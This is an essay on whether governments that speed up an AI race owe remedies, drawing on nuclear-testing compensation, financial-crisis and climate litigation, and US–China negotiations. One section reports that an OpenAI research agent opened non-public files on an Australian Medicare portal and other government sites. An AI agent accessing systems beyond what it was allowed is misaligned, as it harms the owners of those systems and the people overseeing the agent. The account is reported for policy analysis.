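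The claim against Britain was that it had failed to negotiate while improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely. Critics make a similar claim about AI, which also combines an omission with a policy that accelerates the race. The claim against Britain had the further advantage of a treaty that specifically called for states to end the nuclear arms race.

Most of the claims never became cases. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general authority to hear disputes. China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not, so the Marshall Islands invited them to accept it for these claims, but none did.

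Britain objected that, when the case began, it had no legal dispute with the Marshall Islands. The International Court of Justice's judgment, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), depended on two statements by the Marshall Islands. At the United Nations in 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear powers to make greater efforts. At a conference in Mexico in February 2014, it said that nuclear powers were failing to meet their legal obligations. Britain didn't attend that conference, and the statement contained no details of what Britain in particular had done wrong.

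The judges asked whether Britain knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of breaking the law. They split eight to eight, and the court's president used his casting vote in Britain's favour. The court then found, by nine votes to seven, that it couldn't proceed to the merits. It dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan the same day, also because it found no dispute. It never decided whether any of the three countries had broken a duty to negotiate.

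A country that wants to accuse the United States of worsening an AI race should first send it a letter naming the policy and the duty it allegedly breached, then wait for a reply. This would take little effort. The Marshall Islands sent no such letter and lost its case on an objection that half the judges rejected.

A letter wouldn't solve the larger problem that neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general authority. A country could sue either of them only with the defendant's consent or under a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. Britain also argued that the court shouldn't judge it without the other nuclear powers present, but the judges didn't need to decide that. A state sued over an AI race would surely raise the same objection, because a court can't easily decide whether the United States raced recklessly without considering what China was doing. The climate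 opinion suggests that a claim against one state can succeed without the others, but it didn't decide a dispute between states.

An advisory opinion doesn't require states' consent. The General Assembly obtained the opinions of 1996 and 2025 even though powerful states could have refused to be sued over the same questions. The Assembly could likewise ask what states must do about dangerous AI. The opinion wouldn't bind anyone or award compensation, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm applies to AI.

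### The OpenAI agent and the Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't notify the agency responsible until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted data. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

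The portal was one of several cases. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner.

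The break-in itself almost certainly doesn't count as American conduct. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in the published account suggests that American officials requested the research or controlled the agent. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI makes no difference unless the agent was working under it. If an American intelligence agency had sent the agent, the break-in would clearly count as American conduct.

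Australia would therefore have to complain about what the US government itself did or failed to do. It could say that the government let a company run powerful agents without requiring it to contain them or report accidents promptly. It could also fairly say that the rules have a gap, because the American criminal law against intentionally breaking into computers fits a human hacker much better than a company whose software did something nobody had asked for.

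It would be harder to show that the gap breached international law in June. Countries agreed in 2015 not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for unlawful cyber operations, but only as a voluntary norm. Britain and New Zealand have doubted that customary law contains a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace. OpenAI's security team doesn't seem to have recorded the incident until August, so the US government is unlikely to have known about it in June. If OpenAI's account is right, the harm also looks too small to fall under the duty to prevent serious cross-border damage.

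Causation would also be difficult to prove. Australia could prove what it spent on its investigation, but it would have to show that a reasonable American rule would have prevented the breach. A requirement to report incidents within three days might have saved Australia weeks of delay without stopping the agent. To connect the breach with an AI race, Australia would also need evidence that OpenAI took less care because American policy had pushed it to hurry, and the published timeline contains no such evidence.

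On these facts, the United States probably owed Australia no compensation. It had good reason to investigate OpenAI and share what it learned, but that is easier to defend as a remedial responsibility than as a legal obligation. Pursuing OpenAI itself is more promising for Australia, and Information Age reports that the Australian government is considering whether the breach violated Australian law.

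The answer could be different after another incident, because due diligence becomes more demanding as states learn more, and the US government now knows about both the Australian breach and the attack on Hugging Face. If another American AI agent shut down a Sydney hospital's computers in 2027, and Congress still hadn't required developers to contain their agents or report accidents, Australia could make a respectable case that the United States had failed to take proper care. The agent's conduct still wouldn't be attributable to the United States, but the harm would be serious and the danger already known.

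## What governments paid for earlier arms races and market failures

Critics who can't win in an international court can still look at what governments have paid for earlier harms and who made them pay. In the cases below, two groups of victims blamed the American nuclear weapons programme, and others blamed governments for a financial crisis and for climate change.

| Case | What critics said the state did | What the state answered | Who decided | What followed |
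|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in Nevada | Exposed Americans to fallout with poor monitoring and few warnings | These were policy choices that courts can't review | Judges refused, then Congress agreed | Fixed payments, over $3.3 billion in all |
| Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands | Displaced islanders and exposed them to fallout | A 1986 settlement ended all claims | The two governments, then a tribunal short of money | Less than 1% of the awards to Bikini and Enewetak |
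| 2008 financial crisis | Supervised lenders too little, or pushed them to lend too much | Nobody saw it coming, and regulators lacked the power to stop it | Congress | Rescue money, mostly for companies |
| Climate, Netherlands | Set too weak a target for cutting emissions | The Dutch share is tiny, and targets are for politicians | Dutch courts | An order to cut emissions, no compensation |
| Climate, United States | Promoted fossil fuels despite knowing the danger | Courts can't run climate policy | Federal courts | Nothing |

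### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded over a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada, and the wind carried fallout over nearby towns. Nearly 1,200 people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries, according to the Tenth Circuit's ruling in *Allen v. United States* (1987). They argued that officials had monitored the fallout poorly and told residents too little about it.

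After a 13-week trial and 17 months of deliberation, a judge ruled in 1984 on 24 sample claims meant to guide the rest. He decided nine for the victims and fourteen for the government, and left one open. He found that the officials' failures included a decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine to children through their milk.

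The appeals court reversed all nine victories in 1987. It held that the government couldn't be sued over these decisions, so it didn't decide whether officials had been careless or whether fallout had caused the cancers.

Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the American government for its employees' carelessness, much as they could sue a private employer. But Congress made an exception for "discretionary" functions, which protects officials' policy choices, even bad ones. Judges apply a two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in 1988 (Tenth Circuit, 1997). They first ask whether the official had a choice. An official who breaks a specific rule has no protection, because the rule left nothing to decide. If there was a choice, judges ask whether it was the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political goals.

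If a postal driver runs a red light and hits someone, the victim can sue. But victims can't sue over an official's decision that the country can afford only ten ambulances for a region that needs twenty. If the official plan for a Nevada test had required weekly milk samples and an officer had skipped them, the families of sick children could have sued.

Staff had followed the safety plans, and the downwinders, the people who lived in the path of the fallout, complained that the plans themselves were bad. The judges thought the government probably could have made better plans, but held that this did not make it liable. They added that it made no difference if officials had never considered a particular danger. Under this rule, a government is safer from lawsuits if it gives its safety officers vague instructions, because nobody can prove that the officers broke them.

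The judges relied partly on a 1953 case about another hurried government programme, in which fertiliser bound for countries devastated by the Second World War exploded in a Texas port. The Supreme Court had also denied those victims compensation, but Congress paid them two years later. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result in *Allen* but complained that the rule "the king can do no wrong" had survived the American Revolution. He wrote that only Congress could help the cancer victims.

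### What Congress paid the downwinders

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress provided compensation for people who had lived downwind of US nuclear tests. They qualify if they lived in a listed area for a set time and later developed a listed disease. The Act also covers people who took part in the tests and people who mined or processed uranium. Claimants don't have to prove that radiation made them ill, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by Shondiin Silversmith.

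That concession matters because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (2005) gives a National Cancer Institute estimate that the tests would cause about 530 cancers among 14,000 exposed Marshall Islanders, in addition to about 5,600 that would have occurred anyway. The chance that the tests caused any one islander's cancer therefore averages only 9%. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so most of these patients would lose, including most of the 530 whom the tests made ill. A government that pays according to a list of places and diseases compensates all 530, but also many people whom the tests never harmed.

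In July 2025 Congress renewed the Act and raised several of the payments. The new sums come from a summary by Legis1.

| Group | Before 2025 | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Participants in the tests | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000, for work up to 1971 | $100,000, for work up to 1990 |
| People exposed to waste from the first atomic bomb programme | Nothing | At least $50,000, or $25,000 for surviving relatives |

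The payment to downwinders has not kept up with inflation. American consumer prices were about two and a half times as high in 2025 as in 1990, so $100,000 now buys less than $50,000 did when the Act began.

By August 2026 the government had awarded over $3.3 billion in compensation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of what American nuclear weapons cost from 1940 to 1996, which the 1998 book *Atomic Audit* estimated at about $5.5 trillion.

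The renewal brought in many new claimants. The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 06/30/2026* (2026) counts 40,222 claims under the renewal. Officials had approved 6,563 of them, worth $457 million, and denied five, while the other 33,654 were pending. Before the renewal, officials had approved 27,313 downwinder claims and denied 5,312.

Payment has depended on politics from the start. Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024, then revived it as part of a tax and spending law that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). Downwinders in New Mexico became eligible only under that law, 80 years after the first atomic bomb exploded there in July 1945. New claims must arrive by the end of 2027. Stone (2025) objects that these expiry dates leave sick people wondering every few years whether Congress will renew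 the programme. A bill introduced in the House in 2026 would extend it by 15 years and raise the maximum payment to $150,000 (Exchange Monitor, 2026, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*).

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation and accepted that the government should take responsibility for the harm. Congress didn't call any official negligent. Anyone who takes the money gives up further claims against the government over the same exposure.

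### The Marshall Islands settlement

The United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time it governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations and had a duty to protect the islanders' health. In 1946 it asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind", according to *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The atoll is still too radioactive for them to return.

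The largest test, in March 1954, dropped fallout on several inhabited atolls. American officials took two to three days to evacuate people from the worst-hit atolls. They knew that people on Ailuk would receive more radiation than the permitted limit, but never evacuated them because they judged the effort too great for the risk. The islanders petitioned the United Nations in 1954 and 1956 to stop the tests. The US government replied that it was taking every possible precaution, and it conducted 49 more tests after the second petition.

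Islanders began suing in American courts in the early 1980s over damage already done. Their government's suits against the nuclear powers over the arms race itself came much later. The two governments settled the islanders' claims in the 1986 Compact of Free Association, in which the United States accepted responsibility for compensating them. It paid $150 million into a fund as a "full and final settlement", and the Marshall Islands gave up every past, present and future claim. The islands had little bargaining power. Gaviria Betancur (2025) reports in *Visit to the Marshall Islands* that they had declared independence in 1979, but the United States didn't recognise it until the Compact took effect.

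A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal decided how much each claimant should get, but the settlement set aside only $45.75 million for the tribunal's awards. The sums below come from the Federal Circuit's 2009 appeal ruling in *People of Bikini v. United States*.

| Atoll | Awarded | Paid in 2002 and 2003 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enewetak | $385.9 million | $1.65 million | 0.43% |
| Bikini | $563.3 million | $2.28 million | 0.40% |

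People with radiation illnesses received a much larger share of their awards than people who had lost their land. The tribunal awarded over $91 million for injuries, according to Briscoe (2025). About $23 million of that was unpaid when the fund ran out in 2009, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands* (2024), so injured people received roughly three quarters of what they were owed. Property awards of $2.2 billion went unpaid.

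The tribunal may have set the land awards too high. The Congressional Research Service found in 2005 that the tribunal had relied on rents influenced by the Marshallese government, which were higher than free-market rents would have been. But even if the correct awards were half as large, Bikini and Enewetak would have received less than 1% of them.

Other estimates make the settlement look more generous. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that about $270 million had been paid out of more than $3 billion awarded, but the $270 million probably doesn't measure how much of the awards was paid. It matches the total the fund was designed to distribute over 15 years for all purposes, including health care and regular payments to the four worst-hit atolls.

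The US government also counts spending outside the fund and puts its total at $850 million, according to OHCHR. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of roughly $600 million. Marshallese officials object that much of this money paid for American research into the effects of radiation, which did little for the people exposed.

The settlement allowed the islands to ask Congress for more compensation if newly discovered injuries made the original sum "manifestly inadequate". They asked in 2000, pointing to declassified records that showed fallout had spread further than they had been told. The State Department concluded in 2004 that the request didn't qualify, and Congress never acted on it. The people of Bikini and Enewetak sued again in 2006, but the courts held that they had no jurisdiction because of the settlement. The Obama administration urged the Supreme Court to turn down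 the islanders' appeal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court*, and the Court turned it down in 2010.

A renewed Compact includes a $700 million trust fund, which the Marshallese government says it will use for people affected by the tests. OHCHR notes that the new agreements aren't presented as providing reparations. PMN's *US Congress passes USD7.1b deal for Pacific nations* reports that the United States has never formally apologised.

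The main flaw was that the two governments set the sum before anyone knew the extent of the damage. If the damage exceeded the sum, the victims had to bear the difference.

### Two ways to blame a government for the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who couldn't afford them, and banks sold bundles of those loans to investors around the world. When house prices fell, the losses caused large banks to fail. Congress set up a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain why, and its members couldn't agree on what the government had done wrong.

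The six members appointed by Democrats wrote the majority report, published in January 2011. They blamed reckless companies and excessive borrowing, but also widespread failures of regulation. The Federal Reserve, for example, had been able to ban abusive mortgages since 1994 but made little use of that power until 2008. Officials had said that nobody foresaw the crisis and that they lacked the power to prevent it. The majority rejected both excuses, because there had been many warnings and regulators had powers they chose not to use.

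Peter Wallison, one of the four Republican appointees, argued in his dissent that there would have been no crisis without federal housing policy. From 1992 the law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, to ensure that a certain share of the mortgages they bought were loans to people with low or moderate incomes. The required share rose from 30% to 56% by 2008. Wallison argued that lenders lowered their standards to meet these targets, until about half of all American mortgages were risky.

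The evidence mostly favours the majority over Wallison. Among borrowers with similarly poor credit scores, 6.2% of mortgages held or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those that other companies had bundled and sold. If the targets had driven the bad lending, one would expect the two companies that had to meet them to have the worst loans. Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Avery and Kenneth Brevoort, compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the income limits for counting towards the targets, and found little sign that the policy had led to worse loans.

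But the majority's account isn't complete either. The other three Republicans pointed out in a separate dissent that several European countries had housing bubbles under quite different rules.

Critics of AI policy divide in the same way. Some, like the majority, blame inaction, in this case Congress's failure to pass a testing law. They need to show that a rule within the government's power would have prevented the harm. Others, like Wallison, blame what the government did, here its permits and talk of a race, and need to show that companies behaved worse where it pushed harder. Trump's permitting order might allow a test like Avery and Brevoort's, in which researchers compare building times for data centres just above and just below the order's 100-megawatt threshold. The comparison would be valid only if developers hadn't enlarged their plans to qualify.

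The two arguments also call for different remedies, more government for the first and less for the second. But both can be true of the same government. For example, a state can push lenders too hard to lend more and never check how they do it.

Ordinary households bore much of the cost of the financial crisis. By the time the commission reported, about four million American families had lost their homes and household wealth had fallen by nearly $11 trillion. Congress authorised $700 billion for a rescue, most of which went to banks and other companies. They repaid most of what they received, and the net cost to taxpayers was about $30 billion. Several banks later paid large settlements over their mortgages, including $16.65 billion from Bank of America in 2014, and part of that money went to struggling homeowners. But a family that sued the Federal Reserve for supervising lenders badly would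 have faced the same rule that defeated the downwinders.

### Why Dutch judges acted and American judges didn't

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government on behalf of nearly 900 citizens. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government lost two appeals, the second in the Supreme Court in December 2019.

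The Dutch government argued that its cuts would make almost no difference because the Netherlands produces only about 0.5% of the world's emissions. The Supreme Court replied that every country must do its part. The government also said that judges were making a decision that belonged to politicians. The judges answered that they had set only a minimum cut and left the government to choose how to reach it.

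In the same year as the first Dutch ruling, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States*. Their case was closer to the charge that a government accelerated an AI race, because they accused the government of promoting fossil fuels with permits and subsidies for decades while knowing the danger. They asked for a court-supervised plan to phase out emissions.

In 2020, a federal appeal court dismissed Juliana v. United States, a climate lawsuit young people had brought against the government, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was hurting at least some of the plaintiffs and that government policy was plausibly a substantial cause of the harm. But they held that a court couldn't design and supervise the plan the plaintiffs wanted for cutting emissions, because it would involve many policy decisions. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton,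 compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid heads for Earth. The Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025 by declining to hear it.

One legal difference was that Dutch courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to take steps to protect people's lives. American courts mostly read the US Constitution as limiting what the government may do to people, and as imposing no general duty to protect them from others.

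The Dutch judges also had a numerical range to work from, because climate scientists had concluded that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020. The Dutch government had accepted this and had once planned a 30% cut. The young Americans instead wanted judges to oversee the remaking of the US energy system.

A case in Montana suggests that both differences matter. The state's constitution gives people a right to a clean and healthful environment, and sixteen young people relied on it to challenge a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. They won in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in December 2024. American judges were willing to act when they had an explicit right to enforce and only had to strike down a law.

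Someone suing over AI in a Dutch court could rely on the same right to life, but AI policy has no equivalent of the 25% figure. If governments agreed on a minimum amount of testing, citizens would have a better chance of making their own government meet it.

### Who pays, and what they admit

In both nuclear cases, the money came from laws or negotiated settlements, not court-ordered damages. But the lawsuits still helped, so a suit can be worth bringing even if it is likely to fail. The trial in *Allen* put the government's failures on public record three years before the victims lost, and the islanders' claims gave Washington a reason to settle.

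Governments also paid without admitting wrongdoing. Congress apologised to the downwinders but blamed nobody. The United States accepted responsibility in the Marshall Islands without apologising, and described many of its payments as *ex gratia*, meaning given as a favour rather than an obligation. Critics who insist that a government admit wrongdoing before it pays may therefore get neither an admission nor a payment.

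The downwinders' payments have risen since 1990, while the Marshallese fund ran out of money and Congress ignored the request to replenish it. An obvious explanation is that most downwinders can vote for members of Congress and the Marshallese can't. Having a vote doesn't guarantee compensation, since the 2025 law still left out downwinders in Colorado and Montana, but people who can't vote, including foreigners whom American AI policy puts at risk, are in a much weaker position.

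The comparison between the nuclear arms race and AI is weakest on what governments paid for. The US government compensated people for fallout and lost land, but not for speeding up the arms race or making nuclear war more likely, although those were arguably the greater dangers. The nuclear cases are therefore a good precedent for compensating the victims of an AI disaster, but a poor one for charging a government because it raised the risk of disaster.

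### Suing a government over AI

An American harmed by AI who sued the federal government for damages would have to overcome the rule in *Allen*, because decisions to speed up a data centre permit or to promote American AI are clear examples of policy choices. Suing over Congress's failure to pass a law would be harder, because the Tort Claims Act makes the government liable only where a private person would be, and a private person can't pass laws. The Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so the shopkeeper in Bolivia couldn't use it.

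A claim would have a better chance if officials broke a specific rule. In the 1988 case that produced the two-step test, the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first getting test results that the law required. If Congress required officials to check a frontier model's safety tests before its release, and they approved a model without doing so, anyone the model harmed in the United States could bring a similar claim. Congress would therefore expose the government to more lawsuits by passing a strict safety law than by doing nothing.

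Governments are more exposed to lawsuits when they use automated systems themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government settled a class action in 2020. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after an official inquiry had found evidence that officials knew the scheme might be unlawful. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI, but a government that used an AI model to make the same decisions could face the same kind of suit. Robodebt's victims had a stronger case than critics of an AI race would, because the government had sent the demands itself and each victim could prove how much it had taken.

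Prominent lawsuits over harm from AI models have targeted companies rather than governments. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also claimed that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release a model ahead of Google. Proof of that would be evidence that competition made a developer less careful, but not that the US government was to blame.

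## Choosing remedies and deciding who moves first

A remedy should address the wrong that the government did. If US permits sped up the race, compensating Bangladesh would leave those permits in force. Similarly, a testing law for OpenAI may do little to reassure Beijing if it was alarmed by US chip controls. A government that has made an AI race worse has six main remedies to choose from.

| Remedy | Wrong it fits best | Main cost | Who can check it |
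|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the policy | A policy that is still adding danger | Whatever good the policy was doing | Anyone, if it is a published rule |
| Regulate developers | Repealing safety rules or never passing any | Slower releases | Inspectors with access to the models |
| Negotiate limits | Threats that made a rival hurry | Lost progress if the rival cheats | The rival, mainly by monitoring chips |
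| Fund safety work | Speed that left too little time for research | Public money | Auditors for the spending, outside researchers for the results |
| Compensate victims | Harm that has already happened | A bill that nobody can predict | The victims |
| Share benefits | Danger to countries that gain little from AI | Money, or sales that companies give up | The countries that receive them |

### How each remedy can fail

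A government may withdraw a policy too late to undo its effects. Washington now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If earlier controls convinced Chinese companies not to depend on American suppliers, lifting the controls won't change their minds. Washington has also changed its chip rules every year since 2022, so Beijing has little reason to think a concession will last.

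Regulation fails if companies can satisfy it on paper. A company required to "test for dangerous capabilities" can choose easy tests, so a good law would let inspectors run their own. Critics of regulation often say that strict rules drive companies abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a threat Trump made in November 2026 to penalise American companies that build data centres in other countries. If he carried it out, companies leaving would be less of a worry.

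Subsidies for safety research can speed up the race they are supposed to make safer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behaved, partly to get AI to do what people want. OpenAI later used this kind of training to turn a language model into ChatGPT, the product that set off the commercial race.

Before funding safety work, a government can ask whether a developer that cared only about profit would pay for it anyway. Such a developer would readily pay to make its model follow instructions better. It would be less willing to pay outsiders to find out whether the model deceives its testers, so public money would add more to that work.

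A government grant for safety can also free up a company's own money for other uses. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety and the government gives it another $100 million for safety. The company can spend the grant on safety and use its own $100 million to buy chips. An auditor who looked only at the grant would find that all of it went to safety, even though the company's total safety spending had not increased.

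Negotiated limits need something that both sides can count, usually chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course will probably lead to human extinction. In their judgement, the risk of losing control of AI is low under a halt and high if the US government races to win. They concede that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

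A limit on chips can go out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs on more than 10,000 chips, and better methods halve the number needed for a given result each year. After three years, 1,250 chips could do what 10,000 did when the treaty began, and a site that small would be much easier to hide.

Sharing the benefits of AI can turn into a sales promotion. If the US government gave every clinic in Bolivia a free subscription to an American chatbot, the clinics might treat patients better, but the developer would also gain users and revenue. Paying for the clinics' cyber defences would do less to speed up the race.

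### Whether the leading state should slow first

Proposals for one country to slow down first usually apply to the United States because it has the best claim to be the leading state in AI.

A leader has more time for precautions. If American developers are twelve months ahead and use three of those months for extra tests, they are still nine months ahead when they release. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader makes AI safer by giving up part of its advantage to take precautions, so a lead doesn't improve safety if the leader won't give any of it up.

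A leader can also make a more convincing offer. If it pauses work at a well-known data centre, it gives up something its rival can see and would like to have. A pause by a country that is behind is less convincing, because that country may only have run out of chips.

The main objection is that a smaller lead can make the race more dangerous, as it does in the same model. This is a good argument against pausing work and leaving the time unused, but a weaker one against using the time for safety. Even then, the leader would have to keep enough of its lead to deter the rival from gambling.

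The other objection is that the rival may not follow, since a country that is just behind has the most to gain from the leader's pause. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

It is hard to say how much time Washington has to spare. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, but also that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both can be true, because a country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in training models. The gap in models limits how long a pause could last, and by Abiri's figures that gap has narrowed a lot.

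The history of nuclear testing includes examples for and against moving first. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. But the Soviet Union had broken an earlier informal pause in 1961, and soon afterwards exploded the largest bomb ever built. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about a year and a half.

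In Kennedy's time, other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but they can't detect an AI training run that way today. An American pause on AI would therefore be riskier than Kennedy's promise to stop atmospheric tests, unless China let someone check its data centres.

On balance, the United States should move first, but with steps that would be worth taking even if China ignored them. For example, it could require independent tests of AI models before release, which would protect Americans whatever China did. It could also offer to make the tests longer if China introduced similar ones.

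### Offers that protect the side that makes them

A country that makes a conditional pledge promises to slow down only if its rival does too. This can help even in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each country scores 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

Suppose each country can sign a pledge to be careful, and the pledge binds only if both sign. If the rival doesn't sign, both countries race and score 1, so signing makes no difference. If the rival does sign, signing raises a country's score from 1 to 3. Signing therefore never leaves a country worse off, although slowing down alone would.

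That holds only if both countries keep the pledge. Suppose it lasts ten months and the scores apply each month. A country that complies throughout scores 30. One that cheats scores 4 a month until its rival notices, and 1 a month after that. The cheating country therefore scores 28 if its rival notices after six months, which is less than it would have scored by complying, but 31 if its rival takes seven months.

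In this example, cheating would be a bad idea even if inspectors took half a year to catch it. But anyone who thinks a few months of secret work could win the race for good should want working inspections before any limit takes effect.

Small reciprocal steps reduce what a country can lose if its rival cheats. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state in an arms race should announce a minor concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to respond. The state would make further concessions only if the other side did something comparable. In an AI race, the United States could pause one project for a month and extend the pause only if China matched it. A rival that cheated would gain about a month, whereas it could gain a year by cheating on a year-long pause. But a month may be too short to find out whether the rival has stopped.

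Limits that take effect only once enough countries have joined are safe for those that sign, but they are easy to block. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several still haven't, including the United States and China. An agreement on AI should probably start with the few states that could win a race and let others join later.

### What the companies and the White House have offered

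Amodei proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, ANI reported.

The first step, letting in evaluators, is the easiest because a company can do it without slowing down. The second, a joint slowdown, may need the government's help. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back production, and a joint slowdown could look very much like that. Congress could make an exception for safety, but it would have to stop companies from using it to keep out new competitors. The third step is for governments. AI company employees have also written a letter asking the US government, which can negotiate with Beijing, to back an international effort.

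The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is more specific. The companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee oversees it all. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing.

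Each company can therefore shop around for a friendly auditor. Banks did something similar before the 2008 crisis, when they paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds and could switch agencies if they didn't like the ratings.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

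On 3 December officials met the six companies and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. Outsiders should be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but none of the announced deadlines covers publishing the auditors' findings.

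The accord partly addresses the charge that Washington let developers skip precautions. It doesn't address the charge that Washington sped them up, because none of its four layers limits how fast developers move. Anthropic has already dropped one voluntary pledge, partly because its competitors hadn't made the same promise, and any signatory could do the same. The accord allows for its measures to become law later. If Congress made them compulsory and stopped companies from choosing their own auditors, it would do much to make up for its failure to legislate.

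### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call from Washington through the channel could stop Beijing from retaliating. But the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

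Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing of a break-in it doesn't know about, and OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the Medicare breach before telling Australia.

Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the talks went ahead.

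Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, before that round was due. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ. On the day of the meeting, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

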